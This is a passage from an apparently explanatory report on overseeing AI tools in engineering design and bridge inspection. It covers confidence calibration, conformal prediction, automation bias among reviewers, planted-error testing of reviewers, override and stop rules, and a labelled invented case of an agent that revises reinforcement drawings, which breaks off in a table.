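The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer given with 99 per cent confidence adds far more to the score than one given with 60 per cent. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options with 25 per cent stated confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester's 0.105. Some of these models now have successors. None of the questions concerned engineering, and one example asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a *Harry Potter* book. The score also depends on accuracy,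 so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity includes a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the models' stated confidence. The researchers reduced the gap by reading the signal and adjusting the stated confidence to match. A design office that uses a commercial model over the internet usually has no access to its internal workings, so it would have to rely on the supplier to make this adjustment.

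### Calibration against checked cases

The office can still compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. If the office checks 500 dimensions that the model gave 95 per cent confidence and finds that 440 are right, it should treat a stated 95 per cent as 88 per cent. Recalibration does this systematically, using checked cases to correct a tool's probabilities. It cannot show whether any one output is right, and it relies on future cases resembling the checked ones.

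Lee and Lee (2026), in *Spatially-Adaptive Calibration for Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Seismic Response Prediction*, show how large the correction can be for a structural tool. They trained a model to predict how far the joints of reinforced-concrete frames move in an earthquake, using computer simulations of 12 frames and 200 artificial earthquakes. The model gave a range for each movement that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time, but did so only 46.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers made every range about 2.1 times as wide, the ranges contained the true value 94.9 per cent of the time.

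The widened ranges were less reliable than that average in strong shaking, when an engineer most needs them to be right. They contained 90.8 per cent of the movements, compared with 99.4 per cent in weak shaking. The best correction also varied with height. It multiplied the variance, which is proportional to the square of the range's width, by 1.94 at ground level and by 5.52 at the second and third floors. Separate corrections for different floors reduced the remaining calibration error by 62 per cent.

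Lee and Lee say that the original ranges could make safety assessments unsafe in more than half of cases. This is probably too high, because a range also misses when the building moves less than predicted. If the misses were evenly split, the movement would exceed the upper limit in about 27 per cent of cases, which is still more than ten times the intended 2.5 per cent. The calibration and test cases came from the same 12 frames, and the simulations assumed that the frames spring back without damage. The study therefore doesn't show that the correction would work for other buildings or for one that cracks.

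Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful for referral. A tool that gives every output 97 per cent confidence and is right 97 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores cannot help an engineer decide which outputs to check. Conversely, a poorly calibrated tool can still flag its errors. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested a model that classifies defects on industrial surfaces and referred every result with confidence below 90 per cent to a person. This caught both of the model's errors, but it meant referring 237 of the 270 test images.

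Both errors were among the 14 images with confidence below 60 per cent. The model got all 223 images with confidence between 60 and 90 per cent right, though its confidence in them averaged only about 80 per cent. Its confidence was therefore much too low, but it still separated the errors from most of the correct answers. A threshold of 60 per cent would have caught both errors with 14 reviews. Adopting it on this evidence would be unwise, because the researchers would be choosing it after seeing where just two errors fell. The 33 images that passed without review were all correct, but so small a sample is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10.6 per cent.

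### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose the county's tool gives probabilities for three crack ratings, "minor", "moderate" and "severe". The county could apply the method in four steps.

1. Inspectors rate 199 photographs that the supplier did not use for training.
2. For each photograph, the county calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the tool gave to the inspectors' rating. A high score means that the tool considered the correct rating unlikely.
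3. It sorts the scores and takes the 190th smallest, because (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For each new photograph, it keeps every rating with a score of 0.85 or less. If the tool gives "minor" 80 per cent, "moderate" 17 and "severe" 3, the set contains "minor" and "moderate".

An inspector then reviews any photograph whose set is empty or contains more than one rating. The sets will contain the correct rating at least 95 per cent of the time on average, even if the tool's probabilities are badly calibrated. A poor tool produces larger sets, which means more work for the inspector.

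This guarantee depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*). Their order must carry no information, so that the new photograph could just as well have been one of the 199. The condition fails if the county calibrates the tool in summer and uses it on salt-stained decks in winter. The county would also need new scores for a new version of the model.

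The guarantee applies to all the sets together, so the error rate can be higher among the photographs a firm decides not to refer to a person. Suppose 400 of 1,000 photographs have a single rating and go through without review. Under the guarantee, about 50 of the 1,000 sets (5 per cent) can be wrong. If all 50 are among those 400, 12.5 per cent of the unreviewed ratings are wrong.

Rare defects cause a similar problem. Delamination is a separation of layers inside a concrete deck, usually caused by corroding reinforcement. According to *Attention Fusion for Bridge Deck Delamination Detection* (Moayedikia and Moayedikia, 2025), 80 to 90 per cent of a typical deck is sound and deep delamination sometimes makes up less than 2 per cent. If 20 of 1,000 locations have deep delamination, a tool could miss all of them and still meet a 95 per cent guarantee.

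Tibshirani and colleagues explain that no method can fully solve this, because without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for each particular case requires sets too wide to be useful. The county can get a separate guarantee for deep delamination by calibrating on confirmed examples of it. A 95 per cent guarantee requires at least 19 examples. Matching the 1-in-350 threshold for the stairs would require at least 349. With deep delamination at 2 per cent of locations, finding that many would mean testing about 17,450 locations.

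Researchers have adapted the method to other kinds of output. *Enhanced Prediction and Uncertainty Modeling of Pavement Roughness* (Ghavami, Naseri and Safi Jahanshahi, 2025) uses it to put ranges around predictions of how rough a road will become, which shows engineers which predictions are least certain. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) uses a variant called conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of a defect that a tool fails to mark. The county would have to choose the loss for cracks carefully, because a tool that misses a tenth of every crack has the same average loss, 10 per cent, as one that completely misses every tenth crack, although the second tool is much more dangerous.

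### Decisions that need a check whatever the score

The cost formula is hard to defend when an error could kill someone. If a firm valued the loss at £2 million, it could skip an £80 check whenever the chance of an error was below 1 in 17,500. The firm would save £80 by exposing people to a risk they never agreed to.

A defender of the formula could point out that engineers already accept small risks of death. The Eurocode's reliability targets allow a small probability of failure, and an hour spent on one check can't be spent on another that might save more lives. This is a good reason not to check the same beam repeatedly, but a much weaker reason not to check it at all. The Eurocode's checking levels require another organisation to check a concert hall's design, however good the engineer, so it would be strange to exempt a tool because its confidence score was 99.9 per cent.

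The two positions also differ less in practice than in principle. The firm would need about 52,000 error-free cases to skip the check under the formula. Almost no firm has that many, so the formula would nearly always require the check too. A mandatory check mainly protects people from a firm that enters an optimistic guess for *p*.

A firm should list the decisions that always need an independent check, such as the final size of a floor beam, a bridge's load limit or the release of a concrete pour. The checker should start from the original drawings or the structure itself, without using the same tool. If the tool used the wrong span, a checker who only reads through its calculation will start from that span and reach the same wrong answer.

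On the other hand, so much checking could remove the reason for buying the tool. Cortis and colleagues require independent review of anything that influences a design decision, and in a design office that could be most of the tool's output. For example, a tool might prepare 500 schedule entries for a housing project, each of which would take a person 15 minutes.

| Approach | Hours of work |
|---|---|
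| No tool | 125 |
| Tool, with a 10-minute review of every entry | 83 |
| Tool, with a 30-minute independent check of the 40 safety-critical entries and a 10-minute review of 46 others | 28 |

The third approach saves more than twice as much time as the second and spends three times as long on each entry where a mistake could hurt someone. It depends on sorting the entries correctly. If the firm treats a fire door as an ordinary door, nobody may check it. The sorting should therefore follow fixed facts, such as whether a door appears on the fire plan, rather than the tool's rating of what matters.

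For some functions, an independent check takes as long as doing the work by hand. The firm can then have an engineer design a beam, for example, and use the tool only to check for mistakes. Similarly, a small surveying practice can use a tool only to suggest further places to look.

### Who sets the threshold and who can stop the tool

A supplier may ship its product with a default threshold of, say, 90 per cent confidence. The supplier doesn't know how serious an error would be on a particular bridge, so the firm should set its own threshold. The person who sets it should be qualified to judge the consequences and be accountable for them. For engineering work in the United States, this would naturally be the engineer in responsible charge. A project manager whose budget benefits from skipped reviews should not be able to change the threshold alone.

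Any qualified reviewer should be able to override an output without asking permission. If a manager disagrees, a second qualified person should decide, and the record should show the original output, the override and the reasons. The AI Act's rules on overriding and stopping a tool probably don't cover most design and inspection tools, so their users will have these powers only if the firm grants them.

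Stopping a tool should be easier than restarting it. A site engineer who sees a detector miss a loose panel should be able to suspend the detector that afternoon, but only the person responsible for the assessment should be able to put it back into use. The firm also needs enough staff to do the work without the tool, or it will be tempted to explain away the error.

A stop rule based on counts will sometimes stop a tool by chance. Suppose the county rates 100 cracks a month and stops the tool after more than five overrides. If inspectors normally override 3 per cent of ratings, the tool has about an 8 per cent chance of being stopped in any month, or roughly once a year, even though nothing has changed. If the override rate doubles to 6 per cent, the rule has only a 56 per cent chance of stopping the tool in the first month. The county could reduce both errors by counting over more ratings,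 but it would then take longer to notice a problem. That delay is a good reason to keep a separate rule that stops the tool after it rates a single severe crack as minor.

Cortis and colleagues advise engineers to record problems and update their controls as they learn. A firm should need less evidence to tighten a threshold than to relax it. One serious miss is enough to justify more reviews while the firm investigates. Before it reviews less, the firm needs results from the current version of the tool on new cases within the approved scope. It also has to check a random sample of the outputs that were not referred, because overrides of referred outputs don't show errors in the rest.

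A clean record can be misleading if reviewers miss errors. Suppose the stair firm reviews every dimension and its engineers find no errors in 1,050 cases. If they catch only 70 per cent of errors, the true error rate could still be about 0.41 per cent, which is above the threshold of 0.29 per cent. The firm would need about 1,500 clean reviews before it could stop checking every dimension. That number is the same whatever share of errors its engineers catch, because a lower share raises the threshold and the possible error rate by the same proportion.

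## Whether human review catches the errors

The stair firm assumed that its engineers catch 70 per cent of the wrong dimensions they review. If 10 dimensions in 1,000 are wrong, 3 of them reach the factory. If the engineers catch only 20 per cent, 8 reach the factory, and the firm still pays £80 for every review. Under all four views of what justifies using a tool, reviewers must catch a high share of the errors, but a firm can't work out that share from the signatures on its review forms.

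### Why a reviewer accepts a wrong output

Automation bias can lead an inspector to act on a wrong output, such as a "minor" rating for a severe crack, or to overlook a problem the tool missed, such as a crack it didn't mark. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both kinds of mistake in aviation and in monitoring tasks. Samsami traces the evidence back four decades, through experiments by Skitka and colleagues and reviews by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) and Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012).

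One reason reviewers leave errors in place is the effort of correcting them. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had correctly extracted values from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task much like checking a bar schedule. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that participants corrected fewer wrong values when a correction took extra work, and that people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. If an engineer can accept a dimension with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the firm has made it easier to accept a wrong dimension than to reject it. Samsami cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people are less likely to check more complex outputs.

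The effect of time pressure is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that earlier findings conflict and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. A firm therefore can't assume that longer reviews will prevent automation bias, although a reviewer does need more than 45 seconds to recalculate a beam.

A wrong output can also look convincing. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. They accepted more of the correct advice (74.7 per cent compared with 69.8) but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent compared with 41.9). The separate verdicts changed decisions only when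 the two verdicts matched, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate in those cases. A design tool that reports "calculation and drawing agree" could mislead an engineer in the same way if both use the wrong span.

An AI tool's good record makes checking its work feel pointless, because even a careful reviewer rarely finds anything to correct. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the 1990s, including Skitka's, on the risk that people defer to a system they know is usually better than they are.

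### Engineers, inspectors and site staff

Few experiments have measured how often practising engineers miss an AI tool's errors. *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024) examined a situation close to the county's. Participants inspected a simulated bridge by drone, either unaided or with an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Vigilance, gaze patterns and the efficiency of visual scanning could all affect performance. This suggests inspectors need to know where they tend to stop looking, but it doesn't give the county a miss rate for its risk register.

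AI can improve inspection overall while making some errors harder to catch. *An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) reports that inspectors were more accurate and had less work when a mobile robot helped them find cracks. *Experiment Report* (2025) describes a larger trial outside construction, in which 276 people looked for defects in video games. They did better with AI help, especially when they also had detailed knowledge of the defects and the design, but the AI's mistakes made their decisions worse. A firm therefore can't tell from an average improvement how well its reviewers will handle the AI's mistakes.

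In *The Human Factor in Construction 4.0*, Farooqui, Hassan and colleagues asked 33 construction professionals in the United States how they would respond to three situations in which digital outputs conflicted with human judgement. Between 65 and 73 per cent chose to verify the information. The paper puts acceptance without review at only 3 per cent, but its table lists about a third of respondents as accepting or trusting in the safety and cost situations. The situations were also hypothetical, and a site manager who chooses "verify" in a survey may still accept a schedule change without checking it after dealing with dozens of others.

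Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1 to mechanics and electricity problems, two right and two wrong. The students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements, or 7.9 per cent, and some of those who did were highly confident. They did far better than the used-car buyers, probably because a student can work through a short mechanics problem, whereas nobody can calculate the right price of a car. But the students had only four solutions to check and half were wrong, so they had much more reason to stay alert than an engineer checking 200 schedule entries.

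Experience does not always stop people from relying too heavily on AI. In a small study of gear design, *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), one experienced designer simply took the AI's top suggestion. When the AI rated all the options equally, he became frustrated and did not use his own judgement.

### How far results from medicine and aviation transfer

Much of the older evidence comes from doctors and pilots. Looking for a tumour in a scan is similar to rating cracks from photographs, so results from medical imaging are a reasonable guide for the county. They are a weaker guide to beam design, because an engineer can check a bending moment by recalculating it, and a doctor reading a scan has no such check. A pilot may also have only seconds to respond to a wrong instruction, while a design reviewer may have days. However, a reviewer who approves a weak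 beam may never discover the mistake, since a structure can stand for decades without carrying its full design load.

Whether people catch an AI tool's errors depends as much on the kind of participant as on the field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the studies with strong evidence used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts doing something unlike their normal work. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did a realistic task. Mishra and colleagues paid their participants a fixed fee and excluded car dealers, so their figures may exaggerate how often a structural engineer would accept a bad beam.

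Training helps reviewers catch errors, but they still miss many. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point had about 60 per cent lower odds of following wrong advice on easy identification tasks than the general public, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants judged teaching decisions while seeing an AI's labels. When the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and lay participants 75.5 per cent. Engineers are probably better reviewers than most people in these experiments, but the results don't show what share of errors engineers would catch.

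Samsami also cites Green and Chen's work on rules that require people to oversee algorithms. Such rules often give responsibility to someone who lacks the information, time or standing to exercise it, so they give the system legitimacy without controlling it. This applies when a firm names a junior engineer to review a tool that the managing partner chose.

### Rejecting outputs that were right

Reviewers also change correct answers. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that people rejected correct AI advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7 per cent. Participants were right between 61.8 and 66.9 per cent of the time, depending on what they were shown. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted all the advice.

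Deutsch and Oca's students rejected 21.1 per cent of the correct solutions. A reviewer with the students' error rates who checked 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, would reject about 18 of the wrong ones and about 207 of the right ones, so 92 per cent of the rejections would be mistakes. A real reviewer would probably become less suspicious after a few hundred correct outputs, and would then reject fewer correct outputs but miss more errors.

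If a reviewer rejects a bar length from an AI tool and sends it back for recalculation, the firm loses perhaps 15 minutes, but if the reviewer types in a different length, the wrong bar may go to site with the reviewer's approval. When a reviewer overrides a consequential decision, the firm should therefore recalculate the value and have someone other than the reviewer confirm it.

False rejections can also trigger the stop rule. If the county suspends the tool after six overrides and four of them turn out to be the inspector's mistakes, the tool made only two errors. The county should count an override as a tool error only after someone has established the right rating, but it can pause the tool in the meantime.

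### Judging before seeing the output

The remedy with the best evidence is for the reviewer to reach a judgement before seeing the AI's. Berger and colleagues compared two ways of using AI across ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In the usual method, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The alternative was right 4.45 percentage points more often. The researchers calculated this by combining decisions that people had already made, so nobody has yet shown the same gain in a working inspection team.

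The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right.

| AI's answer | Change in accuracy with separate judgements |
|---|---|
| Right (77% of cases) | +10.4 points |
| Wrong (23% of cases) | −11.9 points |

People who disagreed with the AI's advice usually kept their own answer, so they missed a lot of good advice but were also protected from bad advice. A second person with no stake in the first answer agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong.

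The two rows do not matter equally to an inspector. Suppose a mistake made by following the AI's wrong answer does three times as much harm as one made by rejecting its right answer. The figures above then give a gain of 0.77 × 10.4 = 8.0 and a loss of 3 × 0.23 × 11.9 = 8.2, so the advantage disappears. The county could keep most of the benefit by changing the rule for serious defects so that if either the inspector or the tool rates a crack as severe, that rating stands until a second inspector has examined the crack.

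Separate judgements also take away most of the time saved, because someone still has to rate every crack. The second person had to decide in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. A quicker version for design work is to make a rough estimate before opening the tool's answer. If the clinic's engineer first writes down that a nine-metre beam should be 550 to 650 millimetres deep, a suggestion of 450 immediately looks wrong.

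Whether human review catches errors matters most for the outputs that a tool refers to a person because its confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such cases, and the AI was wrong in 76 of them. One form of help that showed people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. When the tool refers a case to an inspector, the county should therefore hide the tool's rating from him until he has recorded his own.

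Hiding an AI's doubtful answers can also lead reviewers to miss problems. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians working with an AI that gave no answer when it was unsure. This reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but the clinicians missed more of the conditions they were looking for. An inspector might likewise take an empty field to mean that the deck is sound, so the field should say "not rated, inspect".

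### Explanations and written reasons

Suppliers often offer explanations of the AI's advice as a safeguard. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but rejection of wrong advice changed little, from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent. People made better decisions because the AI was usually right, and there was no sign that they had become better at spotting its errors.

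Explanations work better when they make checking quick. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) tested workers at an electronics factory, who made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. Workers did better when the AI added a heatmap to its verdict, showing them where on the product to look. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Links to sources also did more than explanations to discourage people from accepting wrong suggestions. A drawing tool should therefore show the sheet and the exact place where it read a dimension, which is quicker to check than a fluent paragraph about why the dimension is reasonable.

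A firm can also make reviewers write down why they accepted an output. There is little direct evidence that this helps. Mishra and colleagues cite research showing that "cognitive forcing", which deliberately makes accepting advice more laborious, reduces overreliance. Farooqui and colleagues found that respondents with higher scores for accountability were more likely to choose verification in the safety situation, but this was one of 12 correlations tested on 33 people. Reviewers can also easily fake a written reason by pasting in the tool's own explanation. The form should require something the tool did not supply, such as the span the engineer measured on the architect's drawing.

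### Measuring the reviewer with planted errors

A firm can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. For the stairs, a senior engineer could change 20 correct dimensions over a month, keep a sealed list of the changes and restore the right values before anything goes to the factory.

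If the reviewers find 14 of the 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70 per cent, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. If they find 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60 to 79 per cent. The catch rate also helps to estimate how many genuine errors they missed. If the same reviewers found 7 genuine errors that month, there were probably about 10, and about 3 reached the factory.

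The planted errors must resemble the tool's real ones. Anyone would notice a stair riser of 1,700 millimetres, but a reviewer could miss one changed from 170 to 175. Reviewers who know about the test may also work more carefully during it. The firm would benefit from that, but it should then keep planting errors, because the measured rate applies only to reviewers who expect them.

Planted errors measure poor checking and automation bias together. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a proposal by Goddard and colleagues to separate the two by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. The county could ask inspectors to rate 100 cracks unaided, then show them the tool's ratings and let them revise their own. An inspector who misses a severe crack unaided needs training, but if he rates it correctly and then adopts the tool's wrong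 rating, he needs a different procedure.

### How many outputs a person can review

Samsami's demand for a number starts with simple arithmetic. If a tool produces 200 outputs a day and a proper review takes 12 minutes, the firm needs:

200 × 12 ÷ 60 = 40 hours of review a day

Reviewing 200 outputs a day at 12 minutes each takes 40 hours. Few people can concentrate on checking for more than about five hours a day, so the work needs eight reviewers. A firm with two reviewers has 10 hours a day, enough to check 50 outputs, or a quarter of the total. If its records show that those two people reviewed all 200 in a day, an auditor can work out that each review took an average of 3 minutes.

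The firm should base the 12-minute review time on a trial. It could plant errors, give reviewers different amounts of time and use the shortest time in which they still catch most of the errors. If the firm simply asked reviewers how long they need, they might give a time that fits the project programme.

Separate judgements would add work. The first ratings would take one person 40 hours, and a second person would need another 9 to 20 hours if they had to settle as many cases as in Berger and colleagues' data.

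### What a random sample can find

Firms that can't review everything may check a random sample, as RICS allows for outputs produced in large numbers. The formula for a clean test, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that the sample contains no errors. With 2 per cent of outputs wrong and 50 sampled, this is:

0.98⁵⁰ = 36 per cent

More than a third of such samples would contain no errors. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error, the firm would need to review 149 outputs, which would take almost 30 hours at 12 minutes each.

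These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If he recognises a share *r*, the formula becomes (1 − *rp*)ⁿ.

| Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Chance that a sample of 50 reveals nothing | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 149 |
| 70% | 49% | 213 |
| 40% | 67% | 373 |

A weak reviewer therefore makes a clean sample nearly worthless. Two days of production would barely be enough for the last row.

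Checking a sample also misses most of the errors. On a day with 200 outputs and 4 errors, a sample of 50 contains one error on average, and the firm issues the other three unchecked. The firm can use the sample to decide whether to stop using the tool or check the remaining outputs, but it shouldn't describe the unsampled outputs as reviewed. Sampling is therefore not enough for decisions that always need an independent check.

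### When the checker uses the same model

Engineering has never relied on one person to notice every error, as the Eurocode's checking levels show. A checker who calculates a beam from the architect's drawings is hardly exposed to automation bias, because he hasn't seen the tool's answer. Such an independent calculation is the best protection available for a consequential decision, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

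Even so, separate people can make the same mistake. In Berger and colleagues' comparison, when the first person was right to disagree with the AI, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 per cent of the time, despite not having seen its advice. Some cases are hard for everyone. The tool and two inspectors may all miss a faint crack under a salt stain, so a county shouldn't multiply their miss rates together as if they were independent.

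The problem is much worse when the checker asks the same language model. Deutsch and Oca put 20 mechanics questions to GPT-5.1, 100 times each. It chose the same wrong answer all 100 times on two of them. A firm that checked either answer by running the model again would have got the same wrong answer. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.1 and may get those two questions right, but a second run can only expose errors that vary between runs.

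Suppose a tool makes 200 errors in 10,000 dimensions. An independent check that catches 90 per cent of them leaves 20. If the checker instead uses the same model and would repeat 40 per cent of the errors, he will miss those 80 however careful he is. He will also miss 10 per cent of the other 120, so 92 errors will remain.

A model from another supplier should be a better checker than one from the same supplier, but it may have learned from the same textbooks and the same superseded building code. Agreement between models can also persuade people to drop a correct answer. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams abandoned more than 10 per cent of their correct first answers when the AIs agreed on a wrong one. A firm can test a second model by giving it 100 outputs from the first model that the firm knows are wrong. If the second model approves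 60 of them, its approval is weak evidence that an output is correct.

Whether a check is independent depends on its inputs and method as well as on who signs it. A colleague who pastes the drawing into the same AI assistant adds little beyond a second signature. An engineer who measures the span himself and runs conventional software relies on neither the assistant nor its reading of the drawing.

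### Juniors who never learn to check

Every remedy so far depends on people who can do the work without the tool. Engineers usually learn this by doing routine calculations for several years, which are the tasks firms find easiest to give to AI.

Evidence that using AI weakens this ability is limited. Among Deutsch and Oca's students, those who used AI more often tended to be worse at judging its solutions (correlation −0.36). The sample was small, and weaker students may use AI more, so this does not prove that AI use caused the difference. Berger and colleagues also cite research on skill loss among people who work with automated advice. A side benefit of their arrangement is that people keep making unaided judgements.

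In *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability*, Murata, Koizumi and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to mark possible cracks on photographs of bridge decks, leaving the measuring and final assessment to the inspector. They suggest that the marks could help less experienced inspectors learn. They also want inspectors to confirm the marked places instead of searching the whole deck, which could have the opposite effect, because trainees who only ever confirm marks will not learn to find unmarked cracks. On six test images, the software found between 53 and 70 per cent of the crack pixels. Murata and colleagues report that it rarely missed a continuous crack altogether, but they have not yet tested it with practising inspectors.

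A firm can protect its staff's ability to catch errors by having them do some work without the tool. Juniors might design one beam in five by hand before comparing the result with the tool's. The firm could also test every reviewer on a set of planted errors twice a year, with the tool switched off. If the catch rate falls from 70 to 50 per cent, more errors will probably get past review than the firm accepted when it approved the tool, even though the tool hasn't changed.

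## A worked assessment of a tool that revises reinforcement drawings

Suppose a consultancy in England designs highway bridges. When an abutment changes size, a technician works out the new bar lengths, bar counts and totals, then updates the reinforcement drawings by hand. The bridge team wants to give this job to an AI agent. *DrafterBench* (2025) tests language models on the same kind of work. It calls drawing revision one of the most labour-intensive and least technical tasks in civil engineering, based on interviews with more than ten North American construction companies.

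The consultancy, its agent and its test results are invented. All figures about them, including those in this table, are assumed. Figures from real publications are cited.

| Assumed figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Revisions a year | 30 |
| Changed values per revision | 100 |
| Staff time | £60 an hour |
| Revising one value by hand | 6 minutes (£6) |
| Checking one value | 5 minutes (£5) |
| Correcting an error found in review | 10 minutes (£10) |
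| Average loss from an error the reviewer misses | £2,000 |
| Share of errors a reviewer catches | 80% |
| Values a technician gets wrong before review | 1% |

A real firm could measure the 80 per cent with planted errors and the 1 per cent by rechecking a sample of old drawings.

### The scope and the alternatives

The bridge team's request is to "revise abutment drawings when dimensions change". The assessor turns this into a decision scope. The agent may read the existing drawing file, the rest of the set and the new dimensions. It may recalculate the affected bars, update the drawing and its bar schedule, and save the result in a draft folder. It may not issue drawings or change the design calculations.

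The scope also needs to exclude deciding whether new dimensions depart from the agreed basis of the design. The bridge team didn't think of this exclusion, but an engineer has to make that decision before the agent starts work. Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025), a since-superseded version of the UK procedure for approving structures on motorways and trunk roads, requires the designer and the approving authority to agree the basis of the design in a document called an Approval in Principle. If the design later departs from that document, the agreement is no longer valid and the authority must agree a revision.

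The obvious alternative is a rule-based spreadsheet. An engineer enters the width, skew, concrete cover and bar spacing, and fixed formulas return the counts, lengths and totals. Writing and testing one for the consultancy's usual abutments would take an assumed 60 hours and cost £3,600. It would always give the same answer for the same inputs, and correcting a formula once would fix the error for every later job. But it couldn't handle a shape nobody had written a rule for, and a technician would still have to put the values on the drawing.

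Conventional software can be wrong too. *A Flaw in SANS 282's Shape Code 81 Formula*, by the software supplier Micrographics, describes how a user questioned a bar length calculated by the supplier's Probar 2D program, and how the supplier came to question the formula in the South African standard. It also mentions a job on which a wrong scale setting led to the delivery of bars 300 millimetres long instead of 3,000. The consultancy would therefore have to test its spreadsheet as well.

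### What a wrong bar length costs

The loss depends mostly on when somebody finds the error. The table follows 1,000 errors that get past the reviewer, and all its figures are assumed.

| When someone finds the error | Errors | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fabricator cuts the steel | 700 | £200 | £140,000 |
| On site, with new bars in time for the pour | 250 | £1,600 | £400,000 |
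| On site, with the pour a day late | 40 | £24,000 | £960,000 |
| After the pour | 10 | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| All errors | 1,000 | £2,000 on average | £2,000,000 |

As a rough check, American figures suggest that £1,600 is plausible for an error that doesn't delay the pour. DBM Vircon's *The True Cost of Detailing Errors in Reinforced Concrete* cites a rule of thumb that each error costs the fabricator about $1,000 in overheads, before materials. It also quotes Alex Bonfil of McHugh Concrete Construction, a Chicago contractor, who says a steel fixer who works late costs him about $200 an hour, usually for two or three hours. If two fixers each stay two hours, the error costs about $1,800, including the fabricator's overheads. Bonfil puts a delayed pour at about $30,000 a day in overheads, before wages. DBM Vircon sells detailing services, so it benefits if errors look expensive.

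The late pours and the repairs make up 5 per cent of the errors but 73 per cent of the loss. If 40 of the 250 errors put right in time delayed a pour instead, bringing the number of late pours to 80, the average loss would rise to about £2,900. The consultancy may struggle to find the true figure in its own records because, as Get It Right Initiative's *Research Report Revision 3* notes, site teams may refix reinforcement without recording the cost.

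Counting only the direct cost of correcting errors would also understate the loss. The Get It Right Initiative's *A Call to Action* summarises 2015 research that put direct costs at 5 per cent of project value, indirect costs at 7, unrecorded waste at 6 and latent defects at 3. *Design Error Costs in Construction Projects*, a survey covering 139 projects, found that indirect costs (7.36 per cent of contract value) were slightly higher than direct ones (6.85 per cent), although these were practitioners' estimates.

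None of these figures includes injuries. A bar that is too short may not reach far enough into the concrete to carry its load, and nobody can see the bar after the pour. The consultancy therefore treats abutment reinforcement as a consequential decision that always needs a check, whatever the average loss.

### Likely failures and missing data

The most serious failure is a plausible but wrong length that is built into the abutment. The agent might also leave an old value in place, enter the right value for the wrong bar, or carry one mistake into every total.

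The best models in the drawing benchmark by Zheng and colleagues got about half the changed values wrong. The consultancy should take this as a warning, not as the error rate of its own agent, because that agent may use a different model and different instructions.

*DrafterBench* warns that an agent can produce a drawing that looks right while also carrying out extra operations that don't show on it. It also points out that people phrase the same instruction differently but expect the same drawing. The consultancy's test should therefore use requests written by several engineers.

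Three gaps in the data go into the risk register. The supplier won't say which drawings it used to train the agent. Only two of the ten past revisions available for testing have a skewed abutment. Nobody has counted the technicians' own errors, so the 1 per cent figure is a guess.

### Thirty errors in 200 values

An engineer recalculates 20 changed values from each of the ten past revisions, and the consultancy compares the agent's drawings with the engineer's values. The agent gets 170 values right and 30 wrong, an error rate of 15 per cent.

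| Kind of error | Number (assumed) |
|---|---|
| Length or count miscalculated | 18 |
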